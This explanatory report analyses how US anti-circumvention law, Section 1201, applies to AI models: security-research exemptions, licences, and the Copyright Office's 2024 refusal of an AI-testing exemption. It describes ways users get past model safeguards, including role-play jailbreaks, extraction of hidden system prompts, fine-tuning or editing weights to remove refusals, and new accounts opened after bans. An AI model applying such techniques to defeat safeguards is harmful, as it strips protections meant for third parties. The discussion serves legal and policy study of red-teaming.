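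Another set of lawsuits might have decided whether a prompt can be circumvention. In February 2025 the medical AI company OpenEvidence sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, accusing it of using stolen credentials and dozens of deceptive prompts to extract trade secrets from OpenEvidence's hosted system. The complaint included a claim under the 1998 copyright law. OpenEvidence dropped the case in October after Doximity, another company it was suing, bought Pathway, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). OpenEvidence then settled with a third competitor, which left only the Doximity suit.

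A developer can also put a real lock on a model it distributes. For example, a company might sell a medical scanner whose model is encrypted in storage and decrypted only inside a protected chip. An owner who extracts the key does much the same thing as the teacher who decrypts a DVD. Even if the weights are not copyrighted, the company could encrypt them together with copyrighted software. A researcher who wanted to test the scanner would have good reason to seek an exemption.

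Some developers make people log in and accept terms before downloading a model. Using someone else's login might count as circumvention, but once the file is on a user's computer, the login requirement no longer controls what they do with it.

### Could a removal tool be illegal when removal is not?

Section 1201's ban on tools for circumventing copy controls might still cover some tools that remove a model's safeguards. Suppose a developer trains a model not to recite song lyrics it has memorized. That refusal limits copying, so it looks more like a copy control than an access control. A user who removes the refusal does not violate Section 1201, but someone who publishes a program for removing it might, and no triennial exemption could protect that publisher.

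Henderson and Lemley doubt that refusals qualify as copy controls either. They note that a competitor could copy the weights, including memorized lyrics, without triggering a refusal. Someone who wrote a program to remove refusals in general would have another defence, because few refusals concern copyright and so circumvention would not be the program's main purpose. The legal risk seems small, but it is greater for people who publish removal tools than for people who use them.

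### What the licences say

Many developers attach a licence to their weights. Most of these licences allow modification, and they differ mainly in the uses they forbid.

| Licence | Changing the weights | Banned uses | Passing the model on |
|---|---|---|---|
| CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, used for Stable Diffusion (2022) | Allowed | A list that includes giving medical advice | Recipients must accept the same bans |
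| Llama 3.2 Community License (2024) | Allowed, and users own the changes they make | Those in Meta's use policy, which also forbids deliberately removing safety measures | Include the licence, credit Llama and put "Llama" at the start of a derived model's name |
| MIT License, used for DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Allowed | None | Keep the copyright notice and licence text |

The hospital could fine-tune any of these models on its discharge letters. Removing a model's refusals breaks no term of DeepSeek's licence but would breach Meta's policy, whatever the person did with the model afterwards. A red-teamer who removed them only to test how easily it can be done could therefore breach Meta's policy too.

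### Who is bound, and how?

Open-source licences normally rely on copyright. Copying software without permission is infringement, so a user who breaks an important condition loses that permission and can be sued as an infringer. This works only for conditions tied to the owner's copyright. In *MDY*, for example, the ban on bots was only a contractual promise, so players who broke it did not infringe Blizzard's copyright. If copyright doesn't cover weights, users don't need the developer's permission to copy them, and breaking a licence condition would not make them infringers.

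The developer could sue for breach of contract instead, but a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Meta has made people accept its terms before downloading Llama from the official source. Other people upload copies elsewhere, sometimes with the terms changed or missing, and someone who downloads one of those copies may never have agreed to the terms. The uploader may be in breach, but could be an individual with little money, and the developer would have trouble proving its losses.

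Federal copyright law can also override a contract claim that is in effect a copyright claim. Courts disagree about how often this happens. The Seventh Circuit held in 1996 that copyright law generally does not override an ordinary contract between two parties. The Second Circuit was less protective of contracts in 2022, when the lyrics website Genius sued Google for copying its transcriptions. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court refused to let it use its terms of service to control their reproduction.

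Henderson and Lemley expect bans on building competing models to be the least likely to be enforceable, since these come closest to a private copyright. Bans on impersonating people or writing malicious code are more likely to be enforceable because they concern harmful conduct. Meta's ban on removing safety measures falls between the two. Its purpose is safety, but it works by restricting modification, and copyright law gives owners the right to control adaptations.

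In 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its rules on responsible use. Expense can't fully explain this, since some of these companies are rich. Many of them train on data scraped from other people's websites, often against those sites' terms, so a ruling that made such terms easier to enforce could hurt them. In August 2024, the San Francisco City Attorney sued companies for using altered open models to make non-consensual intimate images. The suit relied on California's unfair competition law rather than any model's licence.

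Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislatures to ban harmful uses rather than rely on licences. Developers can choose which breaches to pursue, and they may care more about stopping competitors than preventing abuse. Researchers also have reason to prefer public rules, because under Section 1201 they can ask the Copyright Office for an exemption and read its reasons if it refuses, while under a licence they have to ask the developer whose model they want to test.

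## How did security researchers win an exemption?

People who test software for security flaws have been petitioning the Copyright Office since the round that opened in October 2005. Their first exemption covered only certain music CDs, and they didn't get one covering every kind of computer program until 2018. Security researchers, like people who red-team AI models, often have to break a system's protections to test them.

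### Music CDs, 2006

In 2005 the record company Sony BMG sold CDs that put copy-protection software on customers' computers. There were two programs, MediaMax and XCP, and XCP included a rootkit, which is software that conceals other software from a computer's owner. The rootkit hid the copy protection, but it could also hide other programs, and within days of its discovery people were using it to conceal malicious software. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2006) estimates that the two programs ended up on perhaps half a million computer networks.

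Edward Felten, a Princeton professor, and J. Alex Halderman, then a graduate student there, led the request for an exemption. The software controlled access to the music, so a researcher who disabled it to study or repair the damage risked violating Section 1201. Copyright owners argued that a new exemption was unnecessary because the statute already contained a permanent permission for security testing. The Register thought this permission might cover the work but wasn't sure, and she considered the problem too serious to leave in doubt. She recommended an exemption that let researchers break the lock solely for good-faith testing, investigating or correcting of security flaws, and she took its key phrase from the permanent permission.

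The exemption applied only to lawfully purchased recordings on CD, and only if the lock created or exploited a security flaw. A researcher therefore needed good reason to think a disc was dangerous before breaking its lock to check.

### Video games, 2010

Halderman was an assistant professor at the University of Michigan by the next round. In 2008 he asked for a wider exemption or, failing that, one for PC games whose locks created security flaws. He argued that the Sony rootkit was not an isolated case, citing SafeDisc and SecuROM, two copy-protection systems for games, as further examples. He also argued that if the law discouraged researchers from examining such systems, users would lose their last defence against the flaws.

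He got the video-game exemption in July 2010, on better terms than he had proposed. The U.S. Copyright Office's final rule didn't require the lock to be the source of the danger, so a researcher could investigate a game without knowing in advance whether it was. In return, researchers had to use their findings primarily to promote the security of a computer's owner or operator, and they could not use or keep them in a way that facilitated copyright infringement or other violations of law.

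That exemption expired in 2012 and nothing replaced it. For the next three years, security researchers had only the permanent permissions in the statute.

### Cars, pacemakers and voting machines, 2015

By the sixth round, software ran cars, insulin pumps and voting machines. Academic researchers asked for an exemption covering programs on every kind of system. The Electronic Frontier Foundation asked for one covering vehicles, and the Medical Device Research Coalition, a group of patients and researchers, asked for one covering devices such as pacemakers and glucose monitors. They argued that flaws in this software could injure or kill people and that independent researchers were needed to find them. The permanent permissions didn't give researchers enough assurance that a particular project would qualify.

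General Motors, John Deere and trade associations for carmakers, medical device makers and software companies opposed one or more of the requests. They said that manufacturers often authorized independent research anyway, and that criminals could use published findings to hack cars and medical devices. If there had to be an exemption, they wanted researchers to tell the manufacturer about a flaw and allow time for a repair before the flaw became widely known. Three federal agencies also worried about how an exemption would affect public safety, while NTIA wanted one for all computer programs.

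The Register found that digital locks had hindered legitimate research and that the research was probably fair use. However, most of the evidence concerned consumer products, and she would not extend the exemption to systems such as nuclear power plants and air traffic control. The final rule, in the Federal Register (2015), set these conditions:

- The device had to be a consumer product or voting machine, a land vehicle, or an implanted medical device (or its monitor) that no patient was using or would use.
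- The researcher had to have acquired it lawfully.
- The work had to take place in a controlled environment designed to avoid harm to people.
- The findings had to serve mainly to make such devices or their users safer, and could not facilitate copyright infringement.
- The research could not break any other law, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law.
- Except on voting machines, nobody could start for 12 months.

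The delay gave other agencies time to prepare, and the Register called 12 months the shortest reasonable period. It also took up a third of the exemption's term. Someone who wanted to test the brakes of their own car in November 2015 had to wait until October 2016, and the exemption would expire two years after that. The delay did not apply to voting machines because nobody had offered a safety reason for making those researchers wait.

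The Register supported responsible disclosure but found opinion too sharply divided to set a standard for it, so manufacturers did not get the disclosure rule they wanted. Researchers could decide for themselves whom to tell about their findings and when, as long as they used the findings mainly for security or safety.

### Loosening the conditions, 2018 to 2024

In the next round, researchers asked the Office to remove six limitations from the exemption, and they could now describe how they had used it. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2018) cites three professors, Bellovin, Blaze and Heninger, who had relied on the exemption in their work. They described a security conference where thousands of participants had tested voting machines under the exemption, and the results went to election officials. Opponents replied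 that the existing wording struck the right balance and that removing the limitations could endanger public safety and national security.

Researchers won some of the changes that year and another in 2021.

| Condition in 2015 | Decision in 2018 | Decision in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Only listed kinds of device | Removed | No longer an issue |
| Lawfully acquired device | Kept, with an alternative for systems that a researcher cannot acquire | Kept |
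| Solely for good-faith security research | Kept | Kept |
| Controlled environment designed to avoid harm | "Controlled" removed | Kept as amended |
| Limits on the use of findings | Kept | Kept |
| No violation of any other law | Kept | Replaced by a warning that other laws still apply |

The list of devices was removed because researchers now had many examples of work that it prevented, which the 2015 record had lacked. After the hearings, the Justice Department's computer crime section also sent the Office an unsolicited letter, in which it wrote that many of the changes "appear likely to promote productive cybersecurity research" and supported extending the exemption beyond consumer devices. Removing the list also removed the special rule for medical devices in use by patients, leaving them covered by the general duty to avoid harm.

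Researchers can't buy some systems and take them home, such as the controls of a large building. As an alternative to lawful acquisition, a researcher may test such a system with the authorization of its owner or operator. The owner or operator need not be the company that wrote the software, so a landlord can authorize testing even if that company objects.

Under the clause on other laws in the 2015 and 2018 exemptions, a researcher who broke another law while testing a device also lost the exemption. For example, a researcher who broke a rule on radio transmissions while testing their own wireless door lock could face a circumvention claim on top of any radio penalty. Under the 2021 rule, published in the Federal Register, a researcher who breaks another law is still liable under that law but keeps the exemption. The Justice Department supported the change, although in 2018 it had wanted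 to keep the explicit reference to the anti-hacking law.

The other limits, on access and use, remained because the Register found no specific evidence that they had harmed research. Researchers had said that words such as "solely" discouraged useful work by making them unsure what they could do or publish. The Register also declined to add privacy research by name, because the definition was already broad enough to include it.

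In 2024 the Librarian renewed the exemption without opposition, based on evidence of research into voting machines, smartphones and devices used in finance (Federal Register, 2024). A separate attempt to extend it to AI failed in the same round, according to the title of IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

### What counts as good-faith security research?

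The definition now in force, published by the U.S. Copyright Office, has three parts.

The first is that a researcher's only purpose in getting into the program must be "good-faith testing, investigation, and/or correction" of security flaws. Somebody who unlocks a games console both to look for flaws and to play pirated games does not qualify. But the definition doesn't require a degree or a particular employer, so a teenager with a second-hand router can qualify as easily as a professor. Training is a factor under the statute's permanent permission for encryption research.

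The second part is care, which means the work must happen "in an environment designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public". Meeting this condition seems to depend on how the researcher set up the test rather than on how it turned out. Disabling a car's brakes on a closed track probably meets the condition even if something goes wrong, while doing it on a public road does not, even if nobody gets hurt.

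Finally, the findings must be "used primarily to promote the security or safety" of that class of machines or the people who use them. "Primarily" leaves room for other motives, such as getting published or earning a consulting fee. The researcher also can't use or keep the findings in a way that "facilitates copyright infringement". This condition matters most when the flaw is in the lock itself, since a full account of how to defeat the lock on a film player would also help pirates.

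Researchers don't need the software developer's permission to use the exemption, and they don't have to register with the Copyright Office or report to it afterwards. They decide for themselves whether they qualify, and a court would review that judgment only if somebody sued or prosecuted them.

### Did the feared harms occur?

Opponents predicted in 2015 that criminals would use researchers' findings to attack cars and medical devices. The summaries of the security exemption in the 2018, 2021 and 2024 rulemaking records don't describe any such attack, and nobody opposed the exemption's renewal in those rounds.

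Nobody opposed renewing the exemption for security research in 2024, and that silence is meaningful because the likely opponents were still paying attention. In the same round, three organizations opposed renewing the exemption for repairing medical devices. MEMA, the vehicle-parts makers' association, had opposed an exemption for vehicle security research in 2015. But in 2021 it told the Office that the exemption was encouraging innovation in the industry while limiting the risks to safety and intellectual property, and it called the terms an "appropriate balance".

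This is reasonable evidence that the exemption did no obvious damage, but it can't show that the exemption did no damage at all. Because researchers don't have to report what they do, nobody can count the projects or trace what became of the findings. A criminal who learned of a flaw from a published paper would be unlikely to say so. MEMA was also praising an exemption with conditions, and six parties opposed at least some of the changes researchers wanted that year. The record supports a conditional exemption much better than an unconditional one.

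The benefits are also hard to measure. Petitioners could name researchers who relied on the exemption and systems they tested, but the published summaries don't estimate how many flaws would have been missed without it.

### What the exemption leaves exposed

The exemption protects researchers only against a claim that they broke an access control. It doesn't let them distribute circumvention tools, and the rule's text includes a warning that they may still be liable under other laws, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

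That act has become less threatening. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler, 2025) cites a 2021 Supreme Court decision, *Van Buren v. United States*, that narrowed the act's scope, and a 2022 Justice Department policy against charging good-faith security researchers. The policy only describes how federal prosecutors will use their discretion, so companies can still sue. They may also claim that researchers broke their terms of service. Lawyers have found ways to resist those claims, but it isn't yet clear how well these work.

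Xiao and her co-authors met a less familiar risk when they planned a study of online age checks. They wanted participants to put on simple disguises and present various identity cards to see what the systems would accept. They designed the study to avoid unauthorized access to any computer, but it still required submitting false information. After working with a legal clinic, they concluded that their main difficulty was the law against fraud rather than the law against hacking. They think AI auditors could face the same problem, since they may have to pose as a different kind of user or enter false information to see how a system responds.

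Someone testing an open-weight model on their own computer avoids much of this. They don't access anyone else's system, and they can give the model false information without deceiving its developer.

### Would these conditions work for released weights?

If a legislature banned certain changes to open-weight models, a red-teamer could meet most of the conditions in the security exemption. They could download the model lawfully, remove its safeguards on an offline computer, and use the results to warn the developer and the public. The exemption would not need to list permitted techniques, and such a list could not be used to distinguish red-teamers from misusers.

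The condition on how researchers use their findings would need more work. In 2015 manufacturers wanted time to fix a flaw before the public heard about it. A carmaker can recall cars, slowly, but a developer cannot repair copies of a model that other people have already downloaded. Giving the developer a few months' notice could improve the next model, but it would not protect anyone from misuse of the current one. A red-teamer who published the altered weights would do more harm than one who only described the flaw. The phrase "primarily to promote security" is vague about whether this is allowed, so an exemption for model testing would probably need an explicit rule on publishing altered weights.

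The definition would also leave out some of what red-teamers look for. A model that gives worse medical advice to women than to men has a serious fault, but that fault probably wouldn't count as a security flaw.

The slow pace is the least encouraging part of this history. Researchers won their first exemption in November 2006 and a general one in October 2018, almost twelve years later. For most of that time they asked for much the same permission, to break a lock in order to find flaws, but had to justify it again for each new kind of product. An exemption that listed particular AI models would be out of date within months. It would make more sense to start with the form of the 2018 exemption, which covers programs in general and sets conditions on what the researcher does.

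## Why was an exemption for AI research refused in 2024?

Supporters of an exemption for AI research took almost exactly that approach in the ninth round. They modeled their proposal on the security exemption but widened its purpose, so that people could test AI systems for bias and other harmful output as well as for security flaws. The Librarian refused their request in October 2024.

In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, advised the Librarian of Congress to refuse the exemption because Section 1201 did not seem to be what was holding researchers back. She recommended this even though she thought the research was valuable and probably lawful.

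### From bias to trustworthiness

Jonathan Weiss petitioned in the summer of 2023 for an exemption that would let people bypass access controls on generative AI models solely to research the models' biases. He wanted the exemption to guard against misuse but proposed no wording for it.

Other groups then made most of the case. The first supporting comments came from OpenPolicy, HackerOne (which organizes outside testing of companies' software) and the Hacking Policy Council (which campaigns for legal protection for security researchers). They thought bias was too narrow a subject, since a model can also produce sexual images or help people impersonate others. The Council called the wider subject "alignment" research. Academics from MIT, Princeton and Stanford, filing as the Joint Academic Researchers, preferred "trustworthiness" as a more common and broader term, and the Council adopted it.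 Weiss endorsed the wider request in a reply comment but did not take part in the hearing.

The final wording of the proposed exemption appears in Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers' *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024), a summary of their meeting with the Office that August. The exemption would have covered computer programs on any device or network on which an AI system operates. A researcher's sole purpose would have had to be good-faith testing for "bias, discrimination, infringement, or harmful outputs". The conditions on avoiding harm and on using the findings closely followed those in the security exemption.

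The researcher also had to have acquired the device lawfully or have permission from the owner or operator of the system, a condition that caused trouble later. A researcher can meet it for a car or a router by buying one. But the supporters mostly described research on hosted systems such as ChatGPT, which run on the company's computers, and they wanted to do it without the company's permission.

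### What were researchers afraid of?

At the April 2024 hearing, Harley Geiger, who represented the Council, gave an example that NTIA quotes in its letter. A researcher is testing a hosted model for discrimination when the company notices and suspends the account. The researcher continues by opening another account under a new username, perhaps with a different email address, credit card and IP address. Geiger argued that opening the second account was circumvention and that the researcher needed an exemption to do it safely.

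Something similar had already happened to Reid Southen, an artist who was studying the image generator Midjourney with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. After Southen reported that Midjourney readily produced copyrighted images, the company banned him and added a threat of legal action to its terms. He opened two more accounts to finish the project, but the company banned those too and kept the subscription fees.

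However, when Gelei Deng and colleagues tested whether carefully worded prompts could get chatbots to break their own rules, Baidu suspended accounts after repeated attempts on its Ernie chatbot. The team therefore ran only a small experiment on Ernie.

The academics also submitted an open letter in which more than 350 AI researchers and professionals warned that fear of suspension and legal reprisal was discouraging independent testing. In a position paper, Shayne Longpre and colleagues named Section 1201 as one of the legal risks and said AI companies should promise not to punish good-faith testers.

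The Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers reminded the Office that in earlier rounds it had not required lawsuits or threatening letters as proof of harm. As a fallback, they wanted the Office to say so explicitly if it thought that Section 1201 did not cover the barriers they had described.

### The opponents' case

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Exemptions to Prohibition Against Circumvention of Technological Measures* (2024) lists three filings against the exemption, and none came from an AI developer in its own name. ACT | The App Association represents app makers. DVD CCA and AACS LA, which filed together, license the encryption on DVDs and Blu-ray discs. The third filing came from the Joint Creators, a coalition of trade associations for films, music, video games and news publishing.

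They worried partly about the encryption protecting their own works. Manufacturers had begun putting AI into televisions and disc players, so an exemption for every device "on which an AI system operates" might let people break the encryption on a film on the grounds that the player contained AI. Steven Englund, speaking for the Joint Creators, complained that the exemption would reach "any computer under the sun".

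The opponents also thought that the supporters had misidentified the problem and had not explained which access controls protected AI models or how researchers would get past them. DVD CCA and AACS LA argued that bypassing a model's safety guardrails gives a user no additional access to the underlying copyrighted work. In their view, terms of service were stopping the research, and the Office has no power over those terms. They added that researchers had not shown they were unable, rather than unwilling, to work with AI companies.

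Finally, they thought it was too early for an exemption because Congress and federal agencies were still working out how to govern AI. The Joint Creators did not want petitioners using the rulemaking as a "back-door mechanism to create new law".

### Support from the Justice Department and NTIA

The Justice Department's computer crime section, which had earlier backed looser conditions for security researchers, wrote to the Office two days before the hearing. It thought the security exemption already covered many kinds of research on the security and integrity of AI models, but perhaps not research into bias and other harmful output. It wanted the Office to clarify or amend the existing exemptions to cover that work. In May, Senator Mark Warner similarly suggested that the security exemption include safety flaws, with "safety" defined to include bias.

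NTIA supported a separate exemption and wanted to drop the condition about lawful acquisition or permission, because most of the research in the record would not meet it. It responded to the argument about terms of service by saying that a researcher who breaks a company's terms may face only a small penalty, whereas liability under Section 1201 can be substantial. The ban could therefore deter someone who was willing to risk breaking the terms. The Register had accepted similar reasoning in 2021, when she agreed that security researchers should not lose their exemption over a minor breach of another law.

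But even NTIA doubted that much of the research involved circumvention. It concluded that account requirements and limits on the number of requests probably weren't access controls, and it asked the Office to state this plainly if it agreed.

### How the Register narrowed the question

The Register first narrowed the request to what the evidence covered. She excluded research on AI that doesn't generate content, because nobody had given a specific example of Section 1201 hindering it. She also excluded AI built into phones, televisions and other devices, which removed most of the opponents' concerns about disc players. This left unauthorized research on generative AI systems that companies host online.

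The Register of Copyrights did, however, accept the proposed exemption's broad purpose. In one study in the record, researchers tested prompts in thirteen areas that OpenAI's rules restricted, including malware, fraud and health advice, and their methods barely changed across these areas. She therefore saw no reason to separate research on bias from research on other harmful output.

The researchers did well on the next parts of the legal test. Copyright probably protects at least some of the programs in a hosted system, such as its user interface, although the Register left open whether it protects the model itself. She also found that all four fair-use factors would favor the researchers if anyone accused them of infringement. The remaining question was whether the ban on circumvention was harming their work.

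She gave two reasons for thinking it was not. One was that the companies control their own systems, so even with an exemption, a company could close a researcher's account, restrict how much they used a model or change the model halfway through a study. Longpre and colleagues had themselves acknowledged that legal protection would not prevent suspensions.

This reason is not decisive by itself, because an exemption can be useful without removing every obstacle. A researcher who is prepared to lose an account may still worry about being sued under Section 1201. The Register's other reason was stronger, because the researchers didn't need an exemption if they weren't circumventing access controls.

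### Which techniques count as circumvention?

A login is a standard example of an access control, and the Register accepted that a researcher who hacked past one might violate Section 1201. But the researchers had described opening new accounts or using a colleague's. Most federal trial courts that have considered the question have held that entering valid credentials is not circumvention, even if the person has no right to use them. On this view, Southen did not circumvent an access control by opening more Midjourney accounts, though he may have broken the company's terms.

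Rate limits restrict how many requests a user can send in a given period. A user gets past an access control by supplying something, such as a password, but complies with a rate limit by sending requests more slowly. The Council had described software that waits longer each time the system rejects a request. The Register pointed out that OpenAI teaches its customers to do this, and thought it was closer to obeying the limit than evading it. The Council had also mentioned switching between internet addresses. In a 2016 case about a coupon website, a court had found that blocking some addresses was not an effective access control when the defendants could still reach the site from others.

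The Register then considered three kinds of safeguards that stop a model from producing harmful output: filters, safety training, and hidden instructions that the operator adds to a user's prompt. None of them requires a user to supply a key or go through a special process to gain access. People routinely get answers from these systems by asking about something else.

The boundary between permitted and forbidden prompts is also unclear. In a test of 200 requests, one set of filters blocked 97% to 99% of the harmful ones but also 2% to 5% of the helpful ones. In another study, OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing-related content when nobody was trying to evade them.

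Most of the researchers' evidence about safeguards concerned jailbreak prompts, which are meant to get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. For example, a chatbot that refuses a question about malware may answer it in a role-play. The Register saw no evidence that the system handles such a prompt differently from any other, or that the user has disabled anything. She thought the closest thing to traditional circumvention was adding a string of seemingly random characters to a request, but she doubted that even this differed from clever wording.

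NTIA disagreed about one kind of jailbreak. Operators often train a model not to reveal the hidden instructions they have given it, and NTIA thought that a researcher who uses a jailbreak to extract those instructions is engaging in circumvention. This argument is stronger than the general one about harmful output, because the user gains access to a particular text that someone wrote and tried to keep private. The Register replied only that jailbreaks of the kind described in the record were unlikely to count as circumvention.

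She dealt with fine-tuning in a single paragraph. The academics had cited research showing that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, sometimes without the user intending it. She thought safety training was unlikely to be an effective access control, partly because users could weaken it by accident and partly for the reasons she had already given about safeguards. The point about accidents is debatable, since the law can protect even a weak access control. Her other reasons don't depend on how strong the safeguard is.

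### Why the evidence fell short

The Register also found that none of the researchers' examples connected the harm to Section 1201. Deng and colleagues had limited their work on Ernie because Baidu might suspend their accounts, but they didn't write that they would have evaded the suspensions if the law had allowed it. Southen had finished his project, and there was no evidence that Midjourney had threatened him with a claim under Section 1201. Other teams had tested ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard without reporting any trouble.

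The position paper did not persuade her either. Longpre and colleagues had pointed out that security researchers once needed an exemption, but that involved different research. They had also cited OpenAI's accusation that the *New York Times* had hacked its model, which had no clear link to Section 1201. Their third example, a petition for an exemption to study AI bias, was Weiss's own, so it could hardly count as independent evidence.

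The open letter was the best evidence of a widespread fear, and NTIA gave it considerable weight. The Register thought such statements were too vague, since nobody had named a project that researchers had abandoned because of Section 1201. That is hard to prove because people rarely publish studies they decided not to do. Still, a few accounts from researchers who had dropped a project on a lawyer's advice would have helped.

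The Register agreed that researchers didn't need to produce a lawsuit or a threatening letter. But she doubted that anyone could win a Section 1201 claim over this research, so she wanted some objective reason for the researchers' fear of being sued.

Uncertainty about whether there was a lock at all counted against the 2024 petition. Legal uncertainty had helped the researchers who studied Sony BMG's music CDs in 2006, but they were clearly disabling a lock.

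The Register also thought an exemption could do harm. If only good-faith researchers had permission to write jailbreak prompts, other people might conclude that Section 1201 forbade them to do the same. A journalist or a curious customer who experimented with a chatbot could then seem to be breaking a law that probably didn't apply to them.

### Did researchers win part of what they wanted?

The Council and the academics had asked for a clear statement if they couldn't have an exemption, and they got something close to one. *US Copyright Office adds three classes of temporary exemptions* (Ritti, 2024) reported that the Office would not weigh in on the proposal and considered Section 1201 "ill-suited" to fundamental policy questions about new technologies. That describes the Office's policy position fairly but omits the Register's findings on the techniques themselves.

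In some ways those findings are better for researchers than an exemption would have been. An exemption would have lasted three years and covered only the act of circumvention. If a jailbreak prompt doesn't circumvent an access control, a researcher can use it without an exemption and can probably publish it without violating the ban on circumvention tools.

The findings are less secure than an exemption, though. An exemption is a federal regulation, while these were the Register's views on a record she described as limited, and she qualified them with words like "unlikely" and "does not appear", so a judge could disagree. In its 2025 complaint against Storm-2139, Microsoft alleged that evading its content filters was circumvention, which is hard to reconcile with what the Register wrote a few months earlier. Her view of valid credentials would also help those defendants, because a stolen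 customer key still works.

The Register did nothing about suspended accounts, the researchers' most immediate problem. She noted that she was not approving of people opening new accounts after a ban, and companies remained free to enforce their terms. She also declined NTIA's suggestion to read the existing security exemption as covering biased output, partly because nobody had petitioned to expand it. Researchers got a useful legal opinion but still had to rely on the companies for access.

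The proposed exemption would have protected only people who tested in good faith and took care to avoid harm. The Register's reasoning is just as useful to someone who jailbreaks a chatbot to get help with a fraud, although other laws may still apply. The researchers had proposed conditions for testing AI responsibly, but she concluded that there was probably no ban to exempt them from.

### What about downloaded weights?

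The ruling applies to hosted systems, so it doesn't directly decide anything about open-weight models. The supporters had cited studies of two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 2 and Vicuna, but gave no example of Section 1201 hindering this research. Longpre and colleagues had explained that independent researchers concentrate on Meta's models because they can test downloaded weights on their own computers without the risk of losing an account.

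The text of the proposed exemption therefore didn't match its supporters' evidence. Someone running Llama on their own laptop would meet its terms, because they lawfully acquired the device and need nobody's permission, but nobody had reported a problem with that kind of research. The reported problems involved hosted systems, where the researchers didn't have permission. NTIA mentioned in a footnote that permission might not be an issue for models on local hardware.

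The proposal to drop the condition would have fixed the mismatch, but the Register had "significant reservations" about letting people circumvent controls on somebody else's servers. Running a large model costs money, and she worried that companies might respond to unauthorized use by cutting back free or cheap services. These concerns don't apply to a researcher who runs a model on their own computer and pays for the electricity.

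Much of her reasoning about safeguards would also apply to downloaded models. A trained refusal works the same way on a laptop as on a company's server, and it needs no key in either place. Her paragraph on fine-tuning is particularly relevant, although she was writing about hosted systems.

The Register did not discuss editing a model's weights directly to suppress refusals, or deleting a filter that came with the model. Both look more like circumvention than a jailbreak prompt does, because the statute's definition includes removing or deactivating a protective measure. But she had found that filters and safety training did not effectively control access to a work, and had left open whether copyright protects models at all.

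Encrypted weights, such as those inside a medical scanner, would be a different case, and the 2024 ruling does not prevent a petition about them. The security exemption might already cover a researcher who extracted the key to look for security flaws, but it is less certain that it would cover one looking for bias.

### AI in the 2027 round

The Register encouraged researchers to try again in the next round if they could show that Section 1201 was affecting their work. NTIA later pointed out that the process could not take up new problems before 2027, at a time when independent research on AI was critical.

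It is unclear whether anyone has taken up the invitation. The U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the tenth round names only one of the ten proposed classes, which concerns software repair. The other known petitions, on subjects such as captioning and video games, don't involve testing or modifying AI models, but not all 25 petitions are known, so one of the rest could. AI came up in a renewal, but the issue was training data.

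If nobody has petitioned, the next chance for a new exemption will be the round that ends in 2030. By then the evidence from 2024, most of it about early versions of ChatGPT and its competitors, will be at least six years old.

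## What happened when safety regulators opposed an exemption?

The federal agencies that wrote to the Copyright Office about AI research in 2024 supported the researchers. In 2015, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had asked the Office to refuse an exemption for people who repair or modify the software in their own vehicles, because it expected some of them to disable pollution controls.

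That dispute is closer to the question of removing a model's safeguards than the security researchers' requests were. Pollution controls protect everyone who breathes near a road, most of whom have no stake in a copyright dispute between a carmaker and its customer. A model's refusals also exist largely to protect people other than its user. The Register recommended the vehicle exemption anyway, and in 2021 she recommended an exemption for repairing medical devices, which manufacturers are still fighting.

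### Cars and the Clean Air Act

By 2015 computers controlled the engine and brakes of nearly every new car, and carmakers had locked much of the software. An owner who wanted to trace a fault or retune an engine might have to break a lock first. That year the Office considered two vehicle exemptions, one for security research and one for diagnosis, repair and modification.

In May it wrote to EPA and the Department of Transportation about both. EPA replied on 17 July and the Transportation Department on 9 September, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's list of the letters. The California Air Resources Board also wrote about the repair exemption.

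EPA feared that the exemptions would "slow or reverse gains made under the Clean Air Act", according to a letter quoted in Techdirt's *EPA Sides With GM In Telling Copyright Office That Copyright Should Stop*. It also thought they would make the act's ban on tampering harder to enforce. The act already made it illegal to disable a vehicle's emissions controls or to sell parts meant to defeat them. But retuning an engine for more power often makes it dirtier, and an owner who can't get into the software can't retune it. The digital lock was therefore useful to EPA, though carmakers had installed it for other reasons.

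Middlebury's *Should research on vehicle software be hidden from the public?* reports that the Transportation Department worried security researchers might publish their findings without fully appreciating the dangers on the road.

Supporters of the exemption mostly replied that copyright was the wrong law for regulating changes to car software. Techdirt argued that if legislators wanted to ban such changes, they should pass a law about car software and debate it in public. It added that an owner can also make a car dangerous with a wrench, and nobody uses copyright to prevent that. One road-safety group, the Center for Auto Safety, also sided with owners. In *Vehicle Owners Given Legal Access to Computer Software in Their Cars* (2015), it accused carmakers of using the locks to monopolize a repair business worth billions of dollars.

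Nine days after the Transportation Department's letter, the EPA accused Volkswagen of cheating on emissions tests. As many as 11 million of its diesel vehicles had software that detected a test and reduced emissions only during it. On the road, they emitted 10 to 40 times more nitrogen oxides than US rules allowed, according to Ars Technica. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which had petitioned for the exemptions, pointed out that carmakers had warned of owners breaking emissions laws while one carmaker was breaking them across a whole fleet. EFF also argued that Section 1201 had shielded the code from outside investigators.

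The scandal helped the owners' case, though perhaps less than EFF suggested. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the excess pollution by measuring exhaust on the road, which didn't require breaking a lock. Volkswagen's fraud is also weak evidence of how careful owners would be. But it weakened the assumption in EPA's letter that software under the manufacturer's control would comply with the law.

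### The terms that owners got

The Librarian granted both vehicle exemptions in October 2015. The repair exemption covered cars, trucks and farm machinery, but it came with several restrictions, which later rounds loosened.

| Term | 2015 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Land vehicles | Land vehicles and boats |
| Who may break the lock | The owner only | Not limited to the owner |
| Entertainment and telematics (remote data) systems | Excluded | Covered, unless the aim is to get at other copyrighted works; subscription services excluded |
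| Purpose | Diagnosis, repair or lawful modification | The same |
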